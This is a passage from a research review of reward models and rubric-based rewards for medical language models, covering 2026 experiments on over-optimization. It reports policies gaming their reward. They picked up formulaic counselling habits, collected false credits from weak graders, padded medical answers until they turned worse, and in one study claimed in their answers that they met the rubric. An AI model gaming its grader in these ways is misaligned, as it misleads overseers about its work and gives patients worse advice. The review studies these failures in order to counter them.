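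These evaluators mostly lacked the time to check answers, whereas a patient reading medical advice lacks the knowledge. The mechanism should be similar, because approval in both cases depends on what the reader can check, but the experiment did not test medical answers.

### Training on psychologists' preferences

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) found a similar divergence in a clinical task, even though their reward model had learned from the judgments of clinical psychologists. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, they trained the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to write a counsellor's next reply, using prompts from 10,000 private conversation samples. For comparison, they also trained the model to write short stories, with a reward model fitted to people's preferences between stories.

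The outside benchmark for counselling was MindEval, in which one language model plays a patient for ten turns and another rates the conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. For the stories, it was a creative-writing benchmark in which a language model gives scores from 0 to 100.

Baldo and colleagues compared ordinary training with a method that adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, read 32 recent answers, looked for recurring flaws in the ones the reward model scored highly, and could add one new penalty. A smaller model checked every answer for the penalised flaws, and each one it found lowered the reward by 0.5 points. For each task, both runs used the same starting model, prompts and reward model, and lasted 200 steps.

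| Training run | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 | Reward-model score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward-model score kept rising after the benchmark score had peaked and begun to fall, which is over-optimization. GLM 5.2 both played the patient and judged the counselling conversations, so the researchers had two other models rate them too. Late in training, the penalties' advantage was 0.45 points by GLM 5.2's ratings and 0.46 and 0.64 points by the other two models' ratings. No psychologist rated the results.

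Stopping training early would have achieved much of the benefit of the penalties. In counselling, the best checkpoint without penalties scored 0.30 points above that method's late average, which is two-thirds of the late difference between the two methods. However, a developer needs a trustworthy outside judge to find that checkpoint.

The habits were often trivial. Almost none of the counsellor's replies began with "Okay" before training, but about 60% did afterwards. In the other task, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic". Over 90% of the unpenalized counsellor's final replies showed at least one of the 20 bad habits on a list that the penalized run had produced. This model asked several questions in one reply, offered lists of options, explained why a technique works without being asked, and credited clients with insights they had not expressed. When one client said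 that irritation "kinda took over", the unpenalized model reviewed the client's week, brought up a family brunch, listed three techniques and asked what would feel workable. The penalized model asked what it had been like in the moment.

About half of the decline that over-optimization caused on MindEval came from the score for natural, unformulaic language, which fell from 3.29 at the best checkpoint to 2.52 late in training. The clinical accuracy score fell only from 3.66 to 3.54.

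Many of these habits do no harm in a single reply. A psychologist might reasonably like a reply that restates the client's words, and the reward model scored one reply at a time, so it could not detect that other replies did the same. Baldo and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the policy continued its own conversations for up to four replies and the reward model was given the earlier ones. The benchmark score still rose and then fell.

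They also tried to repair the reward model by supplementing its original 30,000 comparisons with about 15,000 that targeted the known habits. Its accuracy on test pairs hardly changed (78.5% before, 78.6% after), and a policy trained on the new reward model exploited mostly different habits. Expert labels evidently don't prevent reward hacking when the policy learns from a reward model trained on those labels rather than from the experts directly.

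### Style copied from reference answers

Preference training can also go wrong when the preferred answer is medically correct. Expert comparisons are expensive, so developers of medical image-reading models often use a dataset's reference answer as the preferred one and the model's own answer as the rejected one. Reference answers tend to be short and structured, while the model's are long and explanatory. The model can then satisfy the DPO objective by learning this difference in style.

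Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) observed this shortcut in medical large vision-language models (LVLMs), in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*. When reference answers were used as the preferred ones, the trained model copied their length and became better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, but its medical accuracy did not improve. Lay people did not choose the preferred answers, so this result concerns how developers build the comparisons more than whose taste the comparisons reflect.

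The researchers also examined which words DPO had made more likely. They had three differently trained models score the same correct chest X-ray reports. DPO gave medical terms the largest boost in only 14% of reports, compared with 59% for the researchers' own method. This comparison shows which model boosted medical terms most, but not the size of the boost.

Their method starts from the model's own answer and changes only the clinically decisive words, such as "left" to "right". The two answers then share a style, and the reward applies only to the words that differ. A second set of pairs blurs the relevant part of the image and reverses the preference, so that the model isn't rewarded for a correct guess without evidence. The table gives the plain average of seven published scores for accuracy on image questions and quality of X-ray reports. (The paper's own averages differ from these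 but put the methods in the same order.)

| Training | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B (medical) | Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct (general) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 66.6 |
| DPO | 64.4 | 66.4 |
| Reward only on the words that differ (RRPO, an earlier method) | 67.6 | 68.1 |
| The researchers' full method | 69.4 | 70.5 |

DPO improved the medical model, mainly on image questions, but gave the general model no overall gain. An earlier method that also limits the reward to the differing words achieved about 65% of the full method's advantage over DPO on one model and 43% on the other. Pinpointing the error therefore seems to help, even without the altered images.

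### One score or many criteria

Other experiments reward answers for meeting written criteria instead of using preference comparisons. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical prompts with GRPO, comparing two kinds of reward. One was a language model's overall rating of each answer. The other used a rubric that a language model had written for each prompt with the help of a reference answer. The best rubric version scored up to about 30% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than the version trained on overall ratings.

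The study also tried a judge that gave a single rating but could compare the answer with an expert-written reference. The best rubric reward matched or beat the reward from this judge, but its advantage over the unaided judge was much clearer. Much of the benefit may therefore come from telling the judge what a good answer contains, whether or not it checks the points one by one.

*Chasing the Tail*, whose theorem concerns errors among the highest-scoring answers, allows a closer comparison. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 5,000 medical questions with GRPO. The reward always relied on GPT-4.1, which either chose between answers to train a reward model or wrote rubrics. GPT-4.1 also judged the results by comparing the policy's answers with Qwen3-8B's, this time without a rubric. HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, was the stricter test. The scores below are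 percentages of full marks.

| Reward | Wins against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 10.8% | 17.2 |
| Reward model trained on the starting model's answers | 26.8% | 30.4 |
| Reward model trained on Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | 22.4% | 28.0 |
| Reward model trained on both | 30.7% | 30.3 |
| Rubric written from the question alone | 21.7% | 30.0 |
| Rubric refined with one pair of Gemini 2.5 Pro answers | 26.5% | 31.6 |
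| Rubric refined with four such pairs | 31.4% | 33.5 |
| Rubric refined with four pairs from a pool of 16 models | 34.4% | 35.1 |

The plain rubric did no better than the reward model trained on the starting model's answers, so splitting one judge's standard into criteria was not enough to improve the policy. The gains came when GPT-4.1 refined the rubric by comparing two strong answers that scored almost the same on the current rubric and adding criteria to distinguish them. For example, two answers about a patient with a dangerous clot behind the eye tied until a new criterion required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

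The reward model made poorer use of strong answers. Adding Gemini's answers to its training data raised the policy's win rate by 3.9 points but left its HealthBench score unchanged. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned superficial features that a language-model judge rates highly. This would be a small, direct example of training that improves rubric-free judgments without improving performance on expert criteria. But the gain in win rate is only about two standard errors on 1,000 questions. The two tests also use different kinds of questions, so the policy may have improved only on the kind it was trained on.

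The comparison also favours rubrics for reasons other than their format. GPT-4.1-mini checked the rubrics, while the reward model was a fine-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters. The researchers risked overfitting that reward model by training it for ten passes over its data instead of the usual one. The best rubrics also drew on a larger and more varied set of answers. With a single pair of Gemini answers per question, the rubrics' advantage on HealthBench shrinks to between one and four points. Even imitating Gemini's answers, without any reward, reached about 30.

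### Longer training with better rubrics

Refinement improved the rubrics most on stronger answers, where it matters according to the theorem. Zhang and colleagues measured how often rubric scores agreed with GPT-4.1's choice between two answers from Qwen3-8B, a fairly strong model. Agreement rose from 40.3% with the plain rubrics to 47.9% with the most diverse refinement. Both figures are below half because the researchers counted ties as errors. On weaker answers, agreement rose only from 66.2% to 69.8%.

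In much longer training runs with plain rubrics, or rubrics refined with one pair, both the win rate and the HealthBench score peaked early and then fell rapidly. With the most refined rubrics, both stayed high until late in training, then declined. Better criteria therefore delayed over-optimization but didn't prevent it. These runs compared rubrics only with one another, so they don't show whether rubrics delay over-optimization longer than a single-score reward model does.

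The refined rubrics also helped in general chat. These tests used separate policies trained on general prompts, and GPT-4.1 again wrote the rubrics and judged the answers. On prompts from Arena, the policy trained with the most refined rubrics beat Qwen3-8B in 35.1% of comparisons, compared with 29.7% for the policy trained with the plain ones. On another set of everyday prompts, the figures were 39.7% and 31.3%. The results show that the method works outside medicine, but they do not measure whether the medical policy became worse at ordinary conversation.

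### Rubrics that explain generic preferences

A rubric can be inferred from ranked answers, so it need not express an expert's standard. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of better and worse answers to a language model and asked it for criteria that would explain the ranking. They kept only the criteria that led a judge to prefer the same answer as the original ranking. They used these data to train two models with 8 billion parameters each, one to write a rubric for a new prompt and one to apply it, which together form a reward model called Rubric-RM.

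Two general reward models ranked the answers to the medical prompts. One was from the Skywork family, whose earlier models did poorly on counselling replies and often favoured jargon and vagueness. The filter then removed any rubric that disagreed with the two models' ranking, so the remaining rubrics expressed a generic standard. If the general models had preferred a fluent answer that left out a warning, for example, the remaining rubrics would have had to justify that preference.

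Rubric-RM scored 68.3 as a judge of HealthBench answers, compared with 51.8 for the same kind of model without Rubric-RM's training. The effect on a policy was much smaller. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 21.6 on HealthBench and reached 22.5 after DPO with preferences from ArmoRM and 22.7 with preferences from RM-R1-7B, both general-purpose judges. With preferences from Rubric-RM, it reached 23.8.

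The comparison with Skywork uses general chat. Liu and colleagues trained the same starting model with DPO and tested it on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares the trained model's answers with another model's. Each test also has a version that adjusts for style or length.

| Source of preferences | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
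|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.3 | 42.8 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 55.1 | 50.3 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| Rubric-RM | 52.9 | 53.1 | 47.0 | 41.3 |

Each reward model scores higher in two of the four columns, and their averages are close (48.6 for Rubric-RM and 47.9 for Skywork). Rubric-RM does better on Arena-Hard when the test corrects for style, which fits the idea that written criteria reduce the influence of presentation. On AlpacaEval, however, Rubric-RM leads only when the test does not correct for length. Liu and colleagues also took the Skywork results from an earlier paper, so the runs may differ in more than the reward model. Rubric-RM's clearest advantage over Skywork was on IFEval (79.5 to 76.0), which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as word limits.

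The change to rubrics therefore did not make general chat worse. But training these policies never involved a conflict between lay and medical standards, because their rubrics came from general preferences.

### Rubrics edited by physicians

In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to comparing the two standards. They collected 7,034 medical questions, each with two answers, mostly from Arena and a dataset of shared chatbot conversations. The sources recorded which answer general annotators had preferred. Three physicians then judged each pair again.

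The physicians matched the original labels in 60% to 64% of cases. All three agreed on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the rest, so two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average. The generic labels thus matched a physician's choice less often than another physician did, but only by six to ten percentage points. Most of the disagreement would have remained if physicians had supplied all the labels.

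GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric for each question from the physicians' majority choice. One physician reviewed the draft and another audited the changes. The work took 632 hours and cost about $15,000. If those hours cover all the steps described, the physicians spent an average of 5.4 minutes per question on three comparisons, a review and an audit, which left very little time to check the medical facts.

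Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on the same questions using each kind of rubric, with Qwen3-32B as the grader in every run. They also distilled the physicians' edits into 119 general principles, such as admitting the limits of advice given without an examination, and derived a third set of rubrics from them. A final run added 16,872 questions with rubrics generated from the same principles.

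| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | HealthBench, hard subset | Medical safety and ethics | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.6 | 5.2 | 66.1 | 15.0 | 13.2 |
| Automatic drafts | 46.9 | 21.2 | 85.3 | 34.9 | 50.5 |
| Edited by physicians | 51.0 | 22.9 | 81.7 | 39.7 | 55.3 |
| Generated from principles | 51.1 | 24.4 | 80.7 | 37.0 | 51.0 |
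| From principles, with more questions | 52.9 | 27.2 | 87.2 | 41.2 | 61.3 |

On the full HealthBench, training with automatically drafted rubrics raised the score by 6.3 points, about 60% of the 10.4-point gain from physician-edited rubrics. On the hard subset, the drafts achieved 90% of the gain from edited rubrics. They also did better than the edited rubrics on the safety and ethics part of LLMEval-Med, a separate medical benchmark. Rubrics generated from the principles, which physicians did not edit individually, did about as well as the edited ones on HealthBench.

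GPT-5.1 wrote the automatic drafts to explain the physicians' choices, so they weren't a generic baseline. No run used the original labels. The comparison measures what further editing adds once the physicians have supplied a preference.

This is also the only experiment in the group that tested a medically trained policy on general chat. Its creative writing score rose from 13.2 to 55.3 with physician-edited rubrics, although every training question was medical. Lyu and colleagues think the rubrics taught the model to follow the user's intent and organize its answers. The small model also had plenty of room to improve because its starting score was very low. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, gained about 40 points on both parts of Arena-Hard when trained with principles and the extra questions. These tests did not show that medical training makes a model worse at general chat.

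The runs usually levelled off within 20 steps, and the researchers stopped them there. That may have been too early to show the late decline in the other two studies' longer runs.

### Putting safety before everything else

To train a policy with ProMedical, Geng and colleagues had to turn their safety-first ranking of answers into a single number. They used the reward

$$r = \min(S_1 + aS_2,\; 1+m) - cS_3, \qquad \text{where } c \geq 1+m.$$

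$S_1$ measures medical accuracy and completeness on a scale from 0 to 1. $S_2$ counts extra merits such as empathy, each worth $a$ points. $S_3$ counts safety violations, each of which subtracts $c$ points. The margin $m$ leaves room to reward merits when $S_1$ is already perfect. If $m = 0.2$ and $c = 1.2$, the best possible answer with one violation scores 0, the same as a harmless answer that meets no criteria. With a slightly larger $c$, an answer with fewer violations always scores higher.

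The guarantee covers individual answers, but training maximizes the average reward across answers. Suppose a new habit makes every answer more useful by 0.15 points but adds a violation to one in ten. The average reward gains 0.15 from usefulness and loses 0.12 to the penalty, so training favours the more dangerous policy. A larger penalty makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The reward model must also detect the violation, which it sometimes failed to do in its developers' tests.

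Geng and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on 10,000 medical instructions, and compared their separate criteria with a single reward that blended them. On their benchmark, overall accuracy was 76.4% with separate criteria and 73.2% with the blended reward. They report a much larger difference in safety, 90.3% against 81.5%, but that figure is unreliable because all three criterion scores for the policy trained with separate criteria are identical to those reported elsewhere for the reward model, which was evaluated on a different test. One set was probably copied by mistake.

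They also describe a reward model variant with a softer safety penalty, under which the policy wrote excessively long answers whose merits outweighed the penalties. The safety-first ranking should prevent this trade-off, but they give no figures for the observation.

On HealthBench, ProMedical's policy outscored policies trained on an existing medical preference dataset and on rubrics in the style of *Rubrics as Rewards*. That comparison simultaneously changes the labels, the criteria and the way they are combined. All the tests were medical, so the effect on general chat is unknown.

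### Whose standard, and in what form

Replacing generic preferences with a physician's rubric changes both the source of the standard, from lay people to experts, and its form, from one score to many criteria. The next table groups the main comparisons by which of these they changed. The share closed is the gain divided by the gap between the lower score and full marks.

| Comparison | Scores | Share closed | Source of the standard | Form |
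|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: reward model, plain rubric | 30.4, 30.0 | none | GPT-4.1 in both | changed |
| Zhang and colleagues: reward model, most refined rubric | 30.4, 35.1 | 7% | GPT-4.1, with better example answers | changed |
| Liu and colleagues: ArmoRM, Rubric-RM | 22.5, 23.8 | 2% | general preferences in both | changed |
| Lyu and colleagues: automatic drafts, physicians' edits | 46.9, 51.0 | 8% | physicians in both, more input in the second | same |
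| Geng and colleagues: blended reward, separate criteria | 73.2, 76.4 (own benchmark) | 12% | same criteria in both | changed |

The scores are on HealthBench except in the last row, and the studies used different models, so the percentages give only a rough sense of scale. Full marks are also a distant target, since the best model in Lyu and colleagues' comparison, a medical model called Baichuan-M2-32B, scored 60.1 on HealthBench. Still, none of these changes closed more than an eighth of the gap to full marks. Rubric training as a whole had a larger effect, but that includes everything a model gains from being trained at all.

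None of these experiments isolates the effect of replacing a lay standard with an expert one. Most changed the form of the reward signal and kept its source roughly constant. *ClinAlign* kept the form constant but used physicians on both sides of its comparison. The counselling experiment used a single-score reward from an expert source and still ended in over-optimization, but it had no matching run with lay labels.

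*ClinAlign* already has the data for a cleaner test, because the same 7,034 pairs carry both general and physician labels. A researcher could train two reward models that differ only in which labels they learn from, then use each to train the same starting policy to the same KL divergence. Drafting rubrics from each set of labels in the same way would also test the effect of using rubrics instead of reward models. The comparison should use a single physician's choices rather than the majority of three, because a majority is less noisy and might produce better results for that reason alone.

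## How models score well on medical rubrics while their answers get worse

Rubrics that express an expert standard are proxies too, so a policy can raise its rubric score without giving better answers. Experiments published in 2026 trace this problem in medicine to grader errors, gaps in the rubric and the way points are added up.

### Points awarded by mistake

To measure the grader's effect, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The training data consisted of 12,519 medical questions with rubrics from RubricHub, a collection written by language models. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the grading but did not contribute to the reward. On the model's answers before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 82.9% of verdicts and the strong grader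 on 92.1%.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers picked out the criteria that the training grader now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this newly credited weight that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}.$$

The sums run over all the criteria for 300 test questions. Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited, and $J$ is 1 if all three panel models mark it as unmet. If a policy gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. A credit that only two of the three models reject counts as valid, so the measure is conservative.

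| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rates for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points in medicine under the weak grader.

The rate can rise even when the policy isn't getting better at fooling its grader. Some criteria pass at one check and fail at the next by chance, because the policy words its answer differently or the grader makes a mistake. Once real improvement stops, these chance changes make up more of the new credits, so the rate rises. The scores are better evidence. The weak grader's reward kept rising until about the end of training, while the panel's score for the same medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36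 by step 450.

The same pattern appeared on HealthBench, which was not used in training. On 1,000 of its conversations, the policy trained with the weak grader improved from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450, losing about 19% of its gain (the paper's text gives 25%, but its published scores don't support this). The policy trained with the strong grader reached 31.9 and finished at 31.6. By this measure, the false credits wasted training, but the weak grader's policy still ended well above its starting score.

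Mahmoud and colleagues had language models explain and classify 53,447 false credits, which fell into three groups of similar size. The examples below are invented. They use a criterion that requires an answer to warn that many cold medicines contain acetaminophen and that too much acetaminophen damages the liver.

| Grading error | Example of what the grader accepts | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
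| Partial credit for a compound criterion | The answer mentions the acetaminophen but not the liver | 36.0% |
| Treating implied content as stated | The answer says to check labels before combining medicines | 34.6% |
| Imprecise matching | The answer makes a general remark about the side effects of painkillers | 29.4% |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the kinds of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

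Some policies exploit their grader more crudely. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained a model on science questions, first to imitate answers written with the rubric in view and then to earn rubric points. The model learned to state that its answers met the rubric. One answer that received full marks said that it was at least 7,000 words long, that its argument was factual and that it met the rubric criteria. A keyword search flagged 75% of the policy's answers for such language. When the same grader re-marked the flagged answers under an instruction to give no credit for these claims, the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

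### What the rubric leaves out

To look for faults that the rubric misses, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the starting model's answers with those of the policy trained with the strong grader, on 500 medical questions. The panel's three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions when they applied the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

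The rubric-free judges also rated five qualities and gave an overall score, all from 1 to 7. The table shows how the average ratings changed with training.

| Quality | Questions from RubricHub | Questions from HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
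| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench. Among the pairs where both kinds of judging produced a majority verdict, the rubric-free judges preferred the starting model 57% of the time, compared with 82% on the RubricHub questions. Answers to HealthBench questions also grew less during training, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

However, the rubric-free judges also followed a standard, one that is harsh on long answers. They were instructed to count false claims and to mark down an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong, and two of the five qualities penalize padding. A physician might accept some extra length for completeness, but no physician took part in this comparison.

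Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from what rubrics reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 questions. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting style, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. In HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. The imbalance is hard to avoid, because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain but can't list every false or irrelevant thing it might include.

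During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy satisfied, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The researchers then followed each question across training, so that differences in difficulty between questions would not distort the result. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), to make more factual claims (0.44) and to make more false ones (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false showed no relationship with the presence criteria met. Longer answers thus seem to contain more errors because they make more claims, not because each claim is less reliable.

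These correlations don't show that presence criteria caused the decline, because many things change together during training. Mahmoud and colleagues say testing this would require changing the rubrics or their weights.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, came close to such a test by changing the reward. They point out that a standard rubric score measures recall, the share of the desired content that an answer includes. Their reward also measures precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both correct and necessary. Each criterion has one credit, which the sentences that address it share equally, so repeating a point earns nothing extra. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold. The reward combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as

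$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}.$$

Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and a 20-sentence answer has a recall of 0.80, but only eight of its sentences are correct and necessary. Its precision is 0.40 and its reward is 0.53. A ten-sentence answer with eight correct and necessary sentences has a precision of 0.80, so even with a slightly lower recall of 0.75, its reward is 0.77. The standard reward would favour the longer answer.

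Ryu and colleagues used the same starting model and rubric-free judging instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. A policy rewarded for recall alone beat the starting model in 10.6% of comparisons on medical questions and 22.1% on HealthBench. Adding precision to the reward raised these figures to 68.0% and 74.1%, and the policy covered about as much of the rubric in much shorter answers. This suggests more strongly than the correlations do that the reversal comes from a reward that doesn't penalize false or superfluous content.

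The result is a limited measure of medical quality. The new reward targets almost the same qualities that the judge's instructions emphasize, so a large gain is unsurprising. The method also uses the rubric to decide which sentences are necessary, so it counts a correct warning as padding if no criterion mentions it.

### Adding up the points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) locates a further cause in the arithmetic. Most rubric rewards are a weighted sum like HealthBench's score, so several easy criteria can make up for an important one that the answer misses. The alternative is to sort the criteria into groups and to award a group's points only if the answer satisfies every criterion in it:

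$$R_{\text{grouped}} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}.$$

Here $W_k$ is the total weight of group $k$, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$. An answer meets a penalty criterion by avoiding the fault it describes.

In a constructed example, a parent writes that a baby has a fever. A long answer gives thorough advice on home care but doesn't mention the baby's age. A short answer only addresses how urgent the situation is.

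| Criterion | Points | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Urgency:* lists warning signs that need emergency care | 3 | yes | yes |
| *Urgency:* says that a fever in a baby under three months needs urgent care | 3 | no | yes |
| *Home care:* recommends fluids | 1 | yes | no |
| *Home care:* recommends light clothing | 1 | yes | no |
| *Home care:* explains how to take the temperature | 1 | yes | no |
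| *Home care:* says when to measure it again | 1 | yes | no |
| **Weighted sum** | | **0.7** | **0.6** |
| **Grouped score** | | **0.4** | **0.6** |

Grouping also reduces the reward for meeting one criterion in isolation and increases the reward for completing a group. Under the sum, always recommending fluids is worth 0.1, whatever else the answer contains. Under grouping, it is worth 0.4 times the chance that the answer meets the other three home-care criteria. If the policy meets each of those independently, the recommendation is worth 0.05 when it meets each half the time and 0.29 when it meets each 90% of the time.

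The group scores are still added together, so the long answer keeps 0.4 points despite its omission. ProMedical's safety penalty is stricter because a single violation can cancel all of an answer's merits.

Before any training, the researchers tested what a summed medical rubric rewards. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without any analysis added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Paraphrasing an answer changed its reward by about 1 point, so the effects of the deletion and the unnecessary test are too small to distinguish from noise. A policy could therefore raise its reward by naming one more relevant item, even if it also dropped its most important recommendation.

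### Higher coverage, lower appropriateness

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions from RubricHub with the summed reward, and measured the coverage and appropriateness of its answers. Coverage is the HealthBench score on the criteria specific to each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and which were not used in training. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the drop came early in training. In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

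In one HealthBench conversation, the user writes only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy's reply ran to 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The first requires the answer to recommend care with enough urgency but without alarmism, and not to be so wordy that the parent might be distracted from seeking care. The second requires it to ask for the missing facts or give advice for each likely situation. Neither gives credit for covering more topics. A policy trained on grouped criteria met both with a reply of 5,277 characters.

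That second policy used the researchers' method, ProRubric. A language model sorts a checklist into two to five groups, rewrites each group as a short paragraph, and adds a failure clause. For example, on a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, an answer that presents the situation as non-urgent loses all the points for recognizing an emergency. Because ProRubric changes several things at once, the researchers also tested simpler variants.

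| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Summed criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Summed, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Summed, with more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Summed, with a KL penalty of β = 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
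| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Summed, with an added criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric, with the same added criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the way criteria are combined into a score does matter. But a grader that read the whole checklist and gave one overall score did as well as ProRubric. The benefit seems to come more from no longer rewarding each criterion separately than from any particular grouping. More than 60% of the loss remained with both methods, and ProRubric's policy was still 17 points below the untrained model.

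An experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests that the criteria are partly to blame, although the paper concludes that they are not. The added criterion in the table requires an answer to address what the user asked, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Under the summed reward, it raised appropriateness by 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping did. The researchers leave it out of their method because it closely resembles the physicians' criteria, so its absence from the rubric is the kind of gap that Mahmoud and colleagues suspected. Adding the criterion and changing how the reward is calculated worked better together than either did alone.

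### Length, the KL penalty and the choice of grader

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly improved their appropriateness, so the researchers infer that length doesn't cause the low appropriateness scores. But the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, and every policy whose answers averaged under 5,000 characters scored above 40 on appropriateness. Those policies also differed from the others in ways besides length, but the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of length below 6,800 characters.

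A strong KL penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness under the summed reward, but coverage ended only 1.8 points above its starting level, so the policy had in effect barely learned anything. At a weaker penalty of β = 0.01, the summed reward produced an appropriateness of 27.9 and a coverage of 27.7, while ProRubric produced 48.0 and 30.5. A moderate KL penalty therefore seems useful in combination with a better reward, but it doesn't correct a poor one.

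Scores fell under all three graders, though by different amounts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced the scores above. The other two graders were GPT-5.6-luna, which comes from a different developer, and Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the model that supplied the training reward.

| Grader of appropriateness | Untrained | Summed | Grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | 34.9 | 36.8 |
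| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | 22.4 | 20.3 |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 | 73.9 | 75.9 |

Summed training lowered the score by only 8.2 points when Doubao-lite graded the answers, compared with 28.1 when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. A developer who used graders from the same family for training and testing would have seen a much milder problem. On about 45% of the physicians' positive criteria, Doubao-lite passed the trained policy's answers and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed them, up from 27.5% for the untrained model's answers. The researchers suggest that many of these answers may still contain the right advice, but buried. In an answer about one emergency, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

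The most successful training in the study used no reward. The researchers fine-tuned the same model to imitate example answers from RubricHub, each the highest-scoring of six under a rubric. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and the overall HealthBench score rose from 26.1 to 35.1, about level with ProRubric's 34.7. The examples may simply have been better than anything the small model could write. Still, using rubrics to choose among six answers did no visible harm, whereas optimizing the policy against them for hundreds of steps did, as the theory of over-optimization would predict. Imitation also lowered the model's score on medical exam questions by 5.7 points.

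### Medicine compared with dialogue and writing

The same study trained separate policies for science, dialogue and writing, again with summed rubrics. Two language models then compared each policy's answers with the untrained model's, without seeing any rubric. The table shows how often they preferred the untrained model's answer, excluding ties and verdicts that changed when the order of the answers was reversed.

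| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

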